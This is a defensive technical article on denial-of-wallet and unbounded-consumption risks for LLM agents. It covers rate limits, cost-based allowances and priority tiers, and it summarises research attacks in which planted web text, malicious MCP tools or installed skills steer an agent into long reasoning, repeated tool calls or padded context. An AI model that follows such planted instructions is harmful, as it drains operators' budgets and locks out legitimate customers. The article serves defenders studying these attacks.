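Before chatbots became common, researchers studied attacks that raise the cost of running a model. *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, described inputs designed to maximise a neural network's energy use or response time. The attacks targeted the hardware and could slow answers or drain batteries.

OWASP's first list of risks for LLM applications, published in 2023, included "model denial of service". The 2025 list expanded this entry and renamed it "unbounded consumption". The old name suggested an attack that makes a model unavailable, but in a denial-of-wallet attack the model answers every request. The new entry describes an application that lets users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so an agent stuck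 in a loop it caused itself would also count.

OWASP published its third list of LLM risks on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Invicti, which sells security testing tools, says the new entry centres on the gap between what a request costs the sender and the operator, and on attacks that exhaust reasoning models. SC Media's account also includes attacks in which material an agent reads leads it to make more and more tool calls, so the attacker needs no access to the chat.

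The wider term also covers model extraction, in which someone queries a model enough times to train a copy on its answers. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, over millions of interactions with models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also say the companies spread their activity over several providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to make it harder to detect.

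Those totals suggest roughly a thousand tokens per interaction, an ordinary length, so no single exchange would look suspicious. The victim is harmed by losing the advantage it gained from developing the model, not by the expense of answering the queries. A billion output tokens cost $10,000 at Sonnet 5.5's current price, and a company that pays for its queries looks like a good customer. The agencies therefore advise providers to look for unusual patterns across accounts and networks, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter answers when they suspect copying.

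OWASP groups model extraction with floods and large bills because all of them depend on an application that allows too much use. This grouping is more useful to a company that develops and sells its own model than to the shop, which rents a model and has no weights or training methods to lose. The same entry includes side-channel attacks that exploit a model's input filters to learn about its weights and architecture. These fit the grouping even less well, because they may not require heavy use. It makes more sense for the shop to read the entry as a warning about availability and cost, and to leave the protection of the model to its provider.

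## Which DDoS defences and rate limits still work at the entrance?

The usual defences against floods still work for an agent service because they discard junk traffic before it reaches the application. They mostly miss requests that look normal, arrive slowly and cost a lot to answer. Limits on the number of requests miss these too. To control such requests, the host has to calculate the maximum cost of each model call and check it against an allowance before making the call.

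### Network floods

A message crosses the network before it reaches the shop agent. The shop can pay for scrubbing, in which a company with very large connections receives the shop's traffic, discards the junk and forwards the rest. A content delivery network (CDN) answers visitors on the shop's behalf from nearby servers in many cities, so a flood spreads across those servers instead of filling the shop's own connection. Because visitors connect to the CDN rather than the shop, the half-finished connections of a protocol attack also stop at the CDN.

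DDoS defences that work on packets and connections carry over unchanged because they don't depend on what the application does with the traffic. AWS says that most network protection for web applications also suits generative AI. AWS Shield covers layers 3 and 4 in its standard version and layer 7 in its advanced version.

The shop has to stop attackers from bypassing the CDN. An attacker who finds the address of the server behind it can flood that server directly, so AWS recommends blocking traffic that doesn't come through the CDN.

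A CDN protects the chat less than the rest of the site. It can serve stored copies of the product pages without contacting the shop, but every chat reply is different, so every message reaches the host. Customers' emails don't pass through the CDN, and each one can start a run. The check on cost therefore belongs immediately before the model call, since every run has to make that call.

### Firewalls and bot detection

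Next, the web application firewall can block addresses with a bad record, reject requests that don't come from a logged-in session, and refuse very large messages. These checks help against floods of chat messages and visitors who paste in whole documents.

The firewall can't estimate what a message will cost, because the host adds most of the context afterwards. On the hundredth turn of the long conversation in the earlier example, the host sends the model about 202,000 tokens, even if the customer has typed only "thanks" and the firewall has inspected only that word.

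Bot detection looks for signs that requests come from a program. AWS cites an estimate that 47% of internet traffic comes from bots, and every bot message that reaches the chat costs the shop money. But blocking all bots would also block legitimate enquiries, such as one from a customer's own AI assistant asking where her parcel is.

### How AWS protected PartyRock

AWS's *Securing PartyRock* describes these defences on a real service. PartyRock is a free website where people build small generative AI applications, such as quiz generators, without writing code. An average use of one of these applications took 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens on Claude 3 Sonnet, which cost AWS about $12 per thousand uses. AWS worried about floods, and also about people who might automate the free service and resell it. It set up five kinds of rule in its own firewall:

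- **Address reputation.** The firewall blocks internet addresses that AWS's threat data links to attacks. In February 2024, this rule blocked 200,000 requests within tens of minutes.
- **Request limits.** One limit applies to each internet address. Another applies to each session, which the firewall recognises by a cookie, so a user who keeps changing address still counts as one. In June 2024, the two limits blocked millions of requests.
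- **Emergency rules.** Staff leave some rules empty until an attack, then search the logs for a trait that the attacking requests share and add it. In January 2024, they used JA3 fingerprints, which summarise how a program sets up an encrypted connection, to stop floods of millions of requests an hour.
- **Registration checks.** New users sign in through Amazon, Apple or Google and then solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.
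- **Bot detection.** A basic check blocks requests that lack a browser's usual identification or come from data centres known for hosting bots. A stricter check runs a small script in the visitor's browser and leaves an encrypted cookie there if the browser passes. If an address sends a surge of requests without that cookie, the firewall makes its visitors run the script before going further. A session with unusually heavy traffic gets a CAPTCHA.

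AWS doesn't give the number of requests at which either limit takes effect. It sells the firewall, and its evidence covers only the requests that the rules blocked. It doesn't report how many abusive requests got through or what they cost.

All five rules examine who is sending requests, how often and with what software, but none counts model tokens. That is reasonable for PartyRock if most uses cost close to the average of 1.2 cents, because the bill then rises roughly in line with the number of requests. The shop agent's bill is harder to predict from request counts, because the hundredth turn of a conversation costs far more than the first.

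The incidents also date from 2024, and agents that operate a real browser can now run the script like any other visitor. AWS's stricter check also looks for signs of browser automation. Bot detection will probably make an attack on the shop more expensive but not prevent it.

### Logins

Requiring a login lets the host limit each account's usage, though it doesn't stop anyone from abusing the chat. Limits per IP address work badly because a whole office or mobile network may share one address, so one abusive visitor could use up everybody's allowance, and because an attacker with a botnet has thousands of addresses.

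Requiring a login only helps if accounts are hard to get in bulk. AWS left part of this screening to Amazon, Apple and Google, which check new accounts themselves. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to limit account creation, detect bots and watch for large-scale API abuse. The advice is about AI tools that break into networks, but it applies here too.

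Unlike a free playground, the shop also has a record of who has bought from it. It could give new accounts a few messages a day and save the full allowance for customers who have placed an order. An attacker would then have to buy a thousand teapots, or take over a thousand customers' accounts, to get a thousand full allowances.

### Why counting requests fails

Suppose the shop lets each customer send 60 requests a minute, which is modest for a website. On Claude Opus 5.5, input costs $4 per million tokens. The same limit then allows very different bills:

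| Size of each request | Input tokens per minute | Cost per minute | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 60,000 | $0.24 | $14.40 |
| 200,000 tokens | 12 million | $48 | $2,880 |

No single request limit works for both rows. To hold the customer with 200,000-token requests to 24 cents a minute, the shop would have to allow only one request every three minutes and 20 seconds. That limit would make the chat almost unusable for a customer with a short question about her parcel.

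A rate limit on the shop's website counts the customer's messages, but one message can lead to several model calls, so the model may receive many more requests than the number of messages the limit allows.

AWS recommends limiting requests per client before they reach the application, and says this also makes it harder to copy a model through its answers. It concedes that such throttling is hard to rely on against DDoS attacks, which use more advanced methods. A request limit is still worth having because it takes few resources to enforce and stops the simplest scripts, but it can't serve as the shop's limit on spending.

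### A limit that counts cost

A better limiter gives each customer an allowance that refills over time. Network engineers have long used this design and call it a "token bucket", a confusing name here because its tokens are permissions to send data, not units of text. The shop can measure the allowance in money, because output, new input and cached input have different prices on Sonnet 5.5.

Suppose each customer can hold up to 30 cents, and the allowance refills by one cent an hour. A ten-turn conversation with caching costs about seven cents in input, so most customers would never notice the limit. On the fifth turn, a model call would go as follows:

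1. The host counts the tokens in the context, which has grown to 12,000. It assumes that the cached copy has expired and that it will have to pay the storage price for everything, or 3 cents.
2. It adds the cost of the longest reply it will accept. With a cap of 1,000 output tokens, that is 1 cent, so the call can cost at most 4 cents.
3. It takes 4 cents out of the customer's allowance. This is the reservation. If she has less than 4 cents left, the host refuses the call and tells her when to come back.
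4. It reserves the same amount from the shop's total for the day. If that fails, it returns the customer's 4 cents and refuses the call.
5. It calls the model. The provider's response reports 10,000 tokens read from the cache, 2,000 newly stored and 300 written as output, which cost 0.9 cents in all.
6. It returns the unused 3.1 cents to both allowances. This is the settlement.

Without the reservation, a script could send 100 messages at once. Each would pass the check because the account still held 30 cents, and together the calls could cost $4. With the reservation, the first seven calls take 28 cents and the host refuses the eighth.

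This only works if the host checks and reduces the balance in one indivisible database operation. Otherwise, two servers could each read the balance before either reduces it, and both could spend the same money.

If a customer disconnects halfway through a reply, the model may keep writing and the provider may keep charging. If the host refunded the whole reservation whenever a connection dropped, an attacker could use the model for free by disconnecting each time. The host should instead cancel the call, charge the customer for whatever use the provider reports, and keep the full reservation if no report arrives.

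The provider's quota usually counts tokens, so the host needs a second tally, in tokens, to track it. Emails need a separate limit because an attacker can forge the sender's address. If the host counted each email against the allowance of the customer it appeared to come from, the attacker could use up that allowance and shut her out of the chat.

Each step of the agent loop is a new model call and needs its own reservation, so an agent might run out of allowance halfway through a task. The shop therefore also needs limits for whole runs.

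### Size, concurrency and fair shares

The reservation depends on a cap on output, because without one the host can't calculate a call's maximum cost. The cap also has to be tight. A cap of 30,000 output tokens on Sonnet 5.5 would reserve 30 cents, the customer's entire allowance, for a reply that might use 300 tokens. But a cap that is too low can cut off a reply mid-sentence, and for a model that reasons before replying, the cap has to cover the reasoning as well.

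An input cap should apply to the whole context, not only the new message. If the shop set the cap at 40,000 tokens, a conversation that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would reach it after 19 turns. The host could then start a new conversation or pass the customer to a clerk.

Developers trying to save tokens can also cut the wrong text. ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks* quotes the security consultant Tracey Hannan-Jones, who warns that shorter prompts may lose security instructions and rules for handling data. The host should drop old messages first and keep the standing instructions. Checks in the host's own code, such as the refund tool's £50 limit, still apply however much the prompt is trimmed.

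A concurrency limit caps how many calls are in progress at once. Allowances limit how much work each customer can start over time, but slow work can still pile up. If one message arrives every second and each answer takes 90 seconds, about 90 answers are in progress at any moment, even if every customer stays within their allowance. The shop could allow each customer one run at a time, cap the total and keep a short queue. Concurrency limits matter most to operators that run their own models, because each unfinished answer takes up memory.

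Fair sharing matters when several organisations use one service. Suppose the shop rents its chat from a company that serves 20 shops, its tenants, through one account with a model provider. The account has a quota of two million input tokens a minute, and the company handles calls in the order they arrive. If an attacker floods one shop's chat, the messages fill the queue and customers of the other 19 shops have to wait.

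The company can instead keep a separate queue for each shop and guarantee each shop 100,000 tokens a minute. It takes calls from the queues in turn, counting tokens so that a shop with huge requests can't take more than its share. When only five shops have customers waiting, they can use 400,000 each. The flood lengthens only the queue of the shop under attack. That shop still needs limits per customer to protect its honest visitors.

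Ordinary users can also exhaust a shared pool. IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* reports that the Army announced unlimited tokens for its staff in May 2026, emptied the pool by mid-June and had to restore limits. The pool reportedly held 100 million tokens, and employees had started with at least 200,000 a month each, so 500 people using their full initial allowance would have emptied it in a month. Even before the change, anyone who ran out automatically received more, so the individual allowances did little to limit use.

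### Priority tiers

Limits decide how much each customer can use, but an organisation also has to decide which work continues when tokens run short. *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*, the October 2026 guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners, proposes three tiers. gHale (2026), in *How to Manage SI Tokens*, calls them mission-critical, operational and productivity uses, and ExecutiveGov describes what belongs in each:

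| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical | Cyber defence, incident response | Reserved capacity |
| Operational | Compliance, policy analysis, other core business functions | Monitoring |
| Productivity | Drafting emails and other routine tasks | Slower service at busy times |

The agencies acknowledge that reserved capacity costs extra, but consider it worth paying for because essential work can continue. They also suggest moving simple tasks to smaller or self-hosted models. For example, the shop could use a small model to sort incoming emails and save its quota on the larger model for customers' questions.

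The tiers contain an attack but don't stop it. The shop's chat is a core business function, so its users would be in the middle tier, including any attacker. The host could slow down the marketing team's email drafts to free tokens, but the attacker could use those tokens too. Only the per-customer limits distinguish the attacker from others in the same tier.

An attacker may be able to reach the top tier as well. SecurityWeek warns that a large malware outbreak could require AI agents to run thousands of investigations at once and use up a quarter's security budget in a weekend. An attacker could cause the same spending by deliberately setting off false alarms. The top tier therefore needs a limit too, with a named person who can raise it during a real incident.

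The guidance also recommends that organisations monitor token use and set alerts for unusual activity or approaching limits. The records need enough detail to trace a problem, because a security team that sees only the shop's total can't tell whether unusual use comes from one customer, a stolen key or a bug in the email tool. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* advises listing all accounts and keys first, then using the provider's records or a proxy to trace spending to its source. It notes that use can spike within hours, so an alert based on the monthly bill would come too late.

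Using several providers, as the agencies advise, protects against an outage at one of them, but it also gives an attacker another budget to drain unless the host applies one spending limit across all of them. If an attacker has exhausted the first provider's quota, switching automatically to the second lets the attack continue there. The host should switch when the provider fails, but not when the shop's own use has jumped. A manual fallback such as a contact form uses no tokens, although a flood of forms would still waste the clerks' time.

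### Does a hard quota give attackers a new target?

A hard quota can make it easier to shut a service down. Suppose the shop caps its chat at $50 a day and has no other limits. An attacker opens two conversations and sends 100 messages in each, waiting just over five minutes between messages so that the cached copy expires. Each conversation costs $25.75 in input, so the two use up the cap after about eight and a half hours. Customers then can't use the chat until midnight. Without the cap, the shop would have paid $51.50 and the chat would have stayed open.

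In that example, the cap does more harm than the attack alone would have. But without the cap, an attacker could still try to use up the model provider's quota or drain the shop's bank balance.

The shop can make the cap harder to exhaust. With the 30-cent allowance, an attacker would need about 167 accounts, instead of two, to spend $50 at once. The shop could also keep $30 of the daily budget for customers with an order, so that new accounts could exhaust only the other $20. An attacker with enough established accounts could still use up the whole budget, but he would have to steal them or buy something with each.

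The total daily budget should reflect what the shop can afford to lose, which is probably much more than it expects to spend. An alert when spending reaches the expected level would give staff time to act before the chat stops. The host can also reduce the service in stages as the budget runs down, perhaps switching first to the cheaper Haiku 5.5, then to a fixed menu for tracking and returns, and finally to the contact form.

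Some companies cap their employees' AI use. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that Apple is setting a hard cap of $200 a day on its engineers' AI use. PMG, an advertising agency, sets a soft cap of $50 a day, and staff who hit it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on cheaper models. PMG's approach works because the company knows its staff and can talk to them. It would work badly in a public chat, where the person asking for more could be the attacker, but the shop can still use it for the staff assistant.

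Defenders' own limits can lock them out too. SecurityWeek compares token pricing to older security monitoring systems that charged by the amount of data they received, which led organisations to collect less and miss things. A team that hits its limit during an attack faces the same pressure to cut back, at a worse time. The shop should agree in advance who can raise the security team's limit and by how much. That person should be able to raise it without relying on an AI agent, which the attack may already have stopped.

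## How can a tool or a web page make an agent exhaust its own budget?

Anyone who controls text that an agent reads can make the agent waste its operator's money. A web page can trigger long reasoning, a tool can require many calls before it returns a result, and a bulky result can stay in the context and add to the cost of every later step. Defences that screen incoming requests don't help, because the request is an ordinary one from a real customer and the waste starts only after the agent begins working on it.

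Suppose a logged-in customer asks the shop agent where her parcel is, and an attacker has planted text on the courier's tracking page. The login, the firewall and the request limit all let her message through, as they should. The host's cost check limits the loss but charges it to her allowance. If the planted text makes the agent spend her 30 cents, she can't ask anything else for several hours, because the allowance refills by only a cent an hour.

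Researchers measure the damage with an amplification factor, the resources used under attack divided by the resources used for the same task without the attack. Different researchers count different resources, so their factors are often not comparable.

### Text that provokes long reasoning

A customer can run up a bill by asking a model to reason at length, and *OverThink* (2025) showed that an outsider can do the same through a document. The researchers added hard, irrelevant problems to text the model needed to answer a user's question. The model worked through them in its reasoning, which users often can't see, and then answered the original question as expected.

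Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and by up to 27 times on FreshQA, which asks about current facts. They rose by at most 12 times on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, probably because its problems already need long reasoning. In early tests on coding agents, the increase reached 12.7 times. Guardrails, filters and paraphrasing the text beforehand did little to stop the attack. *CODE* (2026) later extended the attack to document stores, which many applications search before they answer.

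An agent rereads its earlier steps at every new step, so one planted text can affect every later step. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, tested this on agents that shopped online, handled email or operated a computer. They planted a short text in the agent's instructions or in something it read, such as a web page or an email. The text led the agent to open a page they controlled, which contained a hard problem and a standing instruction to reason at length. The instruction stayed in the context and slowed later steps.

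Under attack, the shopping agent running Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds instead of 30 and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. It still made the right purchase about 96% of the time, compared with 95% without the attack. The plain-language summary of *OTora* calls an agent that takes several minutes to add an item to a cart "effectively broken". The delay also hurts other customers, because slow runs pile up and may reach the service's concurrency limit.

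These figures apply only once the agent has opened the page. With full access to the model's internals, the researchers got the agent to open it in roughly nine out of ten attempts. With only API access, they succeeded in 39% to 58% of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old models.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text the agent reads can also slow down a guardrail that is itself a model. The agent can't act until the guardrail answers, so the guardrail has to stay available too.

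### Tools that stretch one call into many

A cap on output limits how many tokens a single response can use, so an attacker who wants to waste more has to make the agent respond many times. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who runs an MCP tool server that the agent already uses, or who replaces an honest one. The attacker can't change or see inside the user's request, the agent's code or the model.

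In one study, researchers modified legitimate servers by changing only the text that the model reads, such as the descriptions of a tool's arguments and its progress messages. The tool kept its name, but it reported that the work was only partly done and required more calls, each with a long, useless argument, before it returned the true result. The model writes these calls, so the filler counts as output. The output cap applies to each call separately, so a run with six calls can produce up to six times the cap. A search program tried different wordings and kept those that raised the cost while the agent still completed its task.

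They tested six models: Qwen-3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek's output, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. The tasks came from two benchmarks for tool use, with 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL. These are four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Factor | Success, normal | Success, attacked |
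|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The first row has the highest factor of the twelve and the last row has the lowest. Attacked runs used between 57,000 and 91,000 output tokens with every model, while normal runs used between 87 and 1,298, so the factor depends mostly on how few tokens the model normally uses. The absolute token count is more useful to an operator. At Sonnet 5.5's price, 57,255 output tokens would cost 57 cents, and 87 would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

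Task success stayed near normal for Llama 3.3 but fell by 19 percentage points for Llama-DeepSeek. Some of that drop may come from correct answers, because a run under attack counts as a success only if the agent both took the long route and completed the task. A run that ignored the attack and answered correctly counts as a failure.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the attack from *OverThink* on the same tasks, putting the decoy problem in the user's message because there were no retrieved documents. Average token use never exceeded about 13,000 for any model, since the attack inflates only one response. It barely affected Llama 3.3, whose output rose from 260 to 389 tokens on ToolBench.

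The long runs were hard to detect. Two models that judge whether a run is safe each flagged fewer than 3% of them, as did a prompt asking the agent to check its own behaviour. These checks look for harmful content, and the runs were harmful only because of their length.

An operator that rents a model would get a larger bill, but one that runs its own machines would also see other work slow down. The attack raised peak use of the GPU memory that holds ongoing conversations from under 1% in most cases to between 35% and 74%. Ordinary tasks running alongside it on the same machines processed about half as many tokens per second.

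Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator with prewritten tool results, using six open models from 2024 and 2025. Each task came from a single user message and needed one tool. A full agent with other tools might be able to avoid the useless work.

### Installed skills

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on a full agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. People extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions that may include scripts. The malicious skill released the data the user wanted only after the agent completed a multi-stage verification process. It rejected badly formed attempts, so the agent had to repeat them.

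They installed the skill in a local copy of OpenClaw connected to real, paid model APIs, and compared each run with a normal request. Total input tokens rose by between 2.74 and 16.4 times, depending on the model and on how much work the skill demanded. At the most demanding setting:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro's cost rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents, and it returned the right result.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose from under 1 cent to about 2 cents, also with the right result.
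- Claude Sonnet 4.6's cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01. Its context filled up, OpenClaw shortened it, and the run ended without the expected result.

These costs are upper bounds because they leave out the discount for cached text, which made up about 90% of Gemini's input at that setting.

The factors are much smaller than those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, partly because a real agent uses more tokens in normal operation. An ordinary request to OpenClaw took between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, since every call includes the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the documentation of every enabled skill. A bloated skill therefore costs money even when the agent never uses it.

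The models could also run code. DeepSeek soon wrote a script to produce the filler text, and Gemini did the same after writing some of it out itself. This kept their output short but didn't remove the extra steps. Most of Gemini's extra cost came from processing the same context again at each step, which happens in any long run.

The failed Claude run would probably annoy a user more than the other runs, because she would pay a dollar and get nothing. She might try again and pay another dollar. A failure is also more likely to make her suspect the skill, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to let the task succeed.

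### Results that stay in the context

The host sends the whole context at every step, so a tool can raise the bill just by returning a long result. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious or compromised tool that returns plausible results full of padding and gives the agent a reason to continue. The cost then grows as it does in a long conversation.

The experiments covered 243 sessions on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with token counts from the model providers. The paper reports a maximum factor of 14,293, which is a session's total input tokens divided by those in its first call, so it doesn't compare an attack with a normal run. In the shop's uncached 100-turn conversation, the same calculation gives 10.3 million divided by 4,000, or 2,575, without any attacker.

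The cost per session is a better guide. At list prices, which again leave out cache discounts, the 69 attacked sessions for which Zhang and colleagues could calculate a cost averaged 82 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The nine normal sessions averaged 1.4 cents and never exceeded 2.5 cents. Attacked sessions therefore cost about 59 times as much on average, although nine normal sessions are a small basis for comparison.

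Among those attacked sessions, the ones using the simplest attack cost the most, averaging $1.43, but that attack didn't work best on every model. With Llama 3.3, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns. An attack that returned small results at first and larger ones later kept the agent going longer, and its average ratio of total input to first input was 17 times as high. A host that checks only the size of early results could miss it.

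The researchers also measured how much of the cost came from keeping old results in full. They ran 12 tasks on models from two providers and compared keeping every result, deleting old ones and replacing old ones with short summaries. On tasks where the tool kept adding useless data, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives, with cache discounts included. This increase is modest compared with the headline ratio, which suggests that the extra steps mattered more than the extra text in these tasks. The host can't simply delete old results to save that money, because the agent may need them to finish its work.

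Zhang and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 public MCP projects and found visible limits on size, growth, calls or spending in only 71. The scan covered the code of servers and connections, but such limits work best in the host, so the result doesn't show how many agents run without them.

### Errors and tasks that never finish

A tool can also keep an agent busy by failing. Agents commonly retry when a tool reports an error, which is sensible if the fault is temporary. But if the tool reports a temporary fault every time, the agent may keep retrying until something stops it. The malicious OpenClaw skill did this deliberately by rejecting the agent's attempts, but a broken tool could do the same by accident.

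Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier paper, *Breaking Agents* (2025), in which inputs made agents repeat the same or irrelevant actions. Those agents often failed their tasks, so an operator tracking completed tasks would have had some warning.

Ordinary agent programs have weaknesses of this kind too. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium 2026) attributes them to agents' lack of comprehensive controls on resource use. The paper's tool, AgentDoS, sends an agent many varied inputs and steers them towards code that uses a lot of resources. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

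A tool can make an agent waste its budget without reporting anything false. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies business software sold by subscription, where the company running the agent pays for any extra work. The attacker is a customer who supplies a third-party tool that reports whether a background process has finished, then asks the agent to confirm that it has finished before stopping.

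In one example, the agent had to create a chat channel and confirm that the staff directory had finished updating. When no new changes were arriving, the agent made five tool calls and stopped. When changes kept arriving, the tool truthfully reported that the update was unfinished, and the agent kept checking even though it had already created the channel. It made 40 calls in one version of the test and 42 in another.

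The agent stopped there only because it reached its 40-step limit. With a limit of 200, it made 200 calls, an amplification factor of 40. In a case like this, the factor mostly reflects how high the operator set the limit.

The added tool and the matching request each had little effect alone. The agent never used the tool without the request, which led to only seven calls when the tool was absent. Reviewers who examined the tool separately had little to object to, since it did what its description said and finished promptly in a quiet test system. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools they were given, and two detectors from other research flagged three and one.

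This could happen to the shop without an attacker. If a customer asked the agent to make sure her parcel had left the depot, the courier's page might correctly show "awaiting collection" all weekend, and an agent without a step limit could check the page thousands of times.

In Yu and colleagues' tests of other tasks and models, the number of calls rose by 1.4 times on one task and by 60 times on another. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted better than the other three main models on most of the business tasks. These figures aren't typical, because the researchers chose the tasks, simulated the background updates, and in some cases reported the largest count they had recorded. On two of the tasks they compared, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7 times. By a rough estimate that counts repeated context only once, the rise was 1.6 times, so an operator with good caching might lose much less than the call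 counts suggest.

### Comparing the attacks

| Study | Entry point | Test setting | Amplification factor | What the factor compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Results from a tool the host already allows | 243 sessions, six model families, usage reported by providers | Up to 14,293 | All input tokens in a session with those in its first call |
| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | Local OpenClaw installation with paid model APIs, three models | 2.74 to 16.4 | Input tokens with those of a normal request |
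| Li and colleagues | A web page, an email or the agent's instructions | Shopping, email and computer agents in a test system, mostly older models | 5.1 to 10.8 | Visible reasoning tokens with those of an unattacked run |
| Yu and colleagues | A customer's request together with a tool he supplies | Selected tasks with simulated updates, four main models | 1.4 to 94 | Tool calls or API requests with those of an unattacked run |

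The factors in the table don't rank these attacks by danger, because each one measures something different. The highest factor is the one least connected to an operator's bill. *Clawdrain* comes closest to what an ordinary user would experience, because it ran on a complete agent with its usual instructions and tools.

All the figures come from researchers attacking their own test systems, so they don't show how often criminals use these attacks. Whoever writes a token-wasting tool gains nothing directly unless they want to harm or extort the operator.

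### Agents used against other sites

An attacker can also use an agent to harm somebody else. Suppose the shop agent's web tool accepts any list of URLs. A visitor gives it 500 URLs on a small bakery's website and asks for a summary. His one message makes the shop's servers send the bakery 500 requests, and the bakery's logs show the shop's IP address instead of his. If the URLs run searches that take the bakery's server a lot of work, the site may slow down or stop. The shop also pays for the tokens its agent reads.

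This resembles a reflection attack, with the shop's agent in place of the badly configured servers. If the agent reads email, the attacker doesn't have to open the chat, because a planted message might lead the agent to the same addresses.

A limit on the agent's steps may not stop it from exhausting its budget. The largest relative increase in *OverServe* came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use simulated apps. Claude Sonnet 5 normally sent 29 requests to those apps, but under attack it sent a median of about 2,700 within a limit of 60 steps. This is possible because the agent can write a program in one step that sends dozens of requests in a loop. A tool that accepts a list of addresses creates the same problem.

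The host should therefore count outgoing requests to each site, including redirects, across all conversations, since an attacker can spread requests over many chats. The shop agent avoids the problem if its host builds the couriers' web addresses itself, because a visitor then can't send the agent to a bakery's site. The host could also cache each tracking page for a few minutes, so that repeated questions don't each trigger a request to the courier.

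The sites that agents visit have some defences. Many publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Sites can block agents by the name given in their requests, although a hostile program can give a false one. Rate limits don't depend on the program being honest, but if an agent's web tool runs on a model provider's servers, thousands of unrelated users may share a few addresses. A site that blocks those addresses to stop one attacker also blocks its own customers' assistants.

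A site that wants to slow an agent down without blocking it can return status code 429 ("too many requests") with a time to wait before retrying. This works only if the host waits that long. If the host passes the response to the model as an ordinary error, the agent may retry at once and add to the load.

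## How can the cost of a single agent run be limited without breaking the task?

The host can cap the cost of a run by setting a fixed budget and refusing any call that could exceed it. Finishing the customer's task after the budget runs out is harder, and if the host can't do that, an attacker can stop the task by exhausting the budget. One promising solution is to keep a small reserve for a few restarts from the last point the host has verified.

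### A runaway agent without an attacker

According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's report describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) describes a financial services company that used an agent to reconcile its ledger and let it read and write the billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record.

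The average cost was about $3.30 a call. On Sonnet 5.5, that would buy more input than the model can accept at once, so the agent may have used a more expensive model or other paid services. If it used other services, limiting only model tokens would have left much of the cost uncapped.

A spending alert would probably have come too late. InfoQ (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud logs a model call within minutes but takes a day to show its cost in the billing data. The host therefore has to add up the cost itself during the run.

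### Limits on steps, size and time

Eilon Cohen, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, recommends controls including budgets, step limits and timeouts. They work best together because each one fails to prevent some kinds of waste.

An output cap limits how much the model can write in one call, but not how many calls it makes. The tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* got around the cap by increasing the number of calls.

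A step limit ends the run after a set number of passes through the loop. This stops endless retries, but the cost of those steps can still vary widely. In the earlier shop example, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and 20 steps cost $0.92 in input on Sonnet 5.5 without caching. If a hostile tool adds 40,000 tokens at each step instead, 20 steps cost $15.36. One step can also contain many tool calls, so the host should count those separately.

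The host can counter the hostile tool by limiting the size of each result. If each step adds only 2,000 tokens, the run costs $0.92 again. But the removed text might include the delivery date. For a courier's page, ordinary code can extract the status and date and discard the rest. For less predictable sources, the host can save the full text outside the context and let the agent search it, though each search uses another step.

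The host can also trim old results from the context, but this can cost more than it saves when the provider caches text. Suppose the context holds 100,000 cached tokens, which cost one cent to reread on Sonnet 5.5, and the host deletes a 20,000-token result near the beginning. The 80,000 tokens after it no longer match the cached copy, so the host pays 20 cents to store them again. Each later step saves only a fifth of a cent, so the run would need almost 100 more steps to recover that cost. Without caching, the same deletion saves four cents at every step. Shortening a result before it enters the context is usually better.

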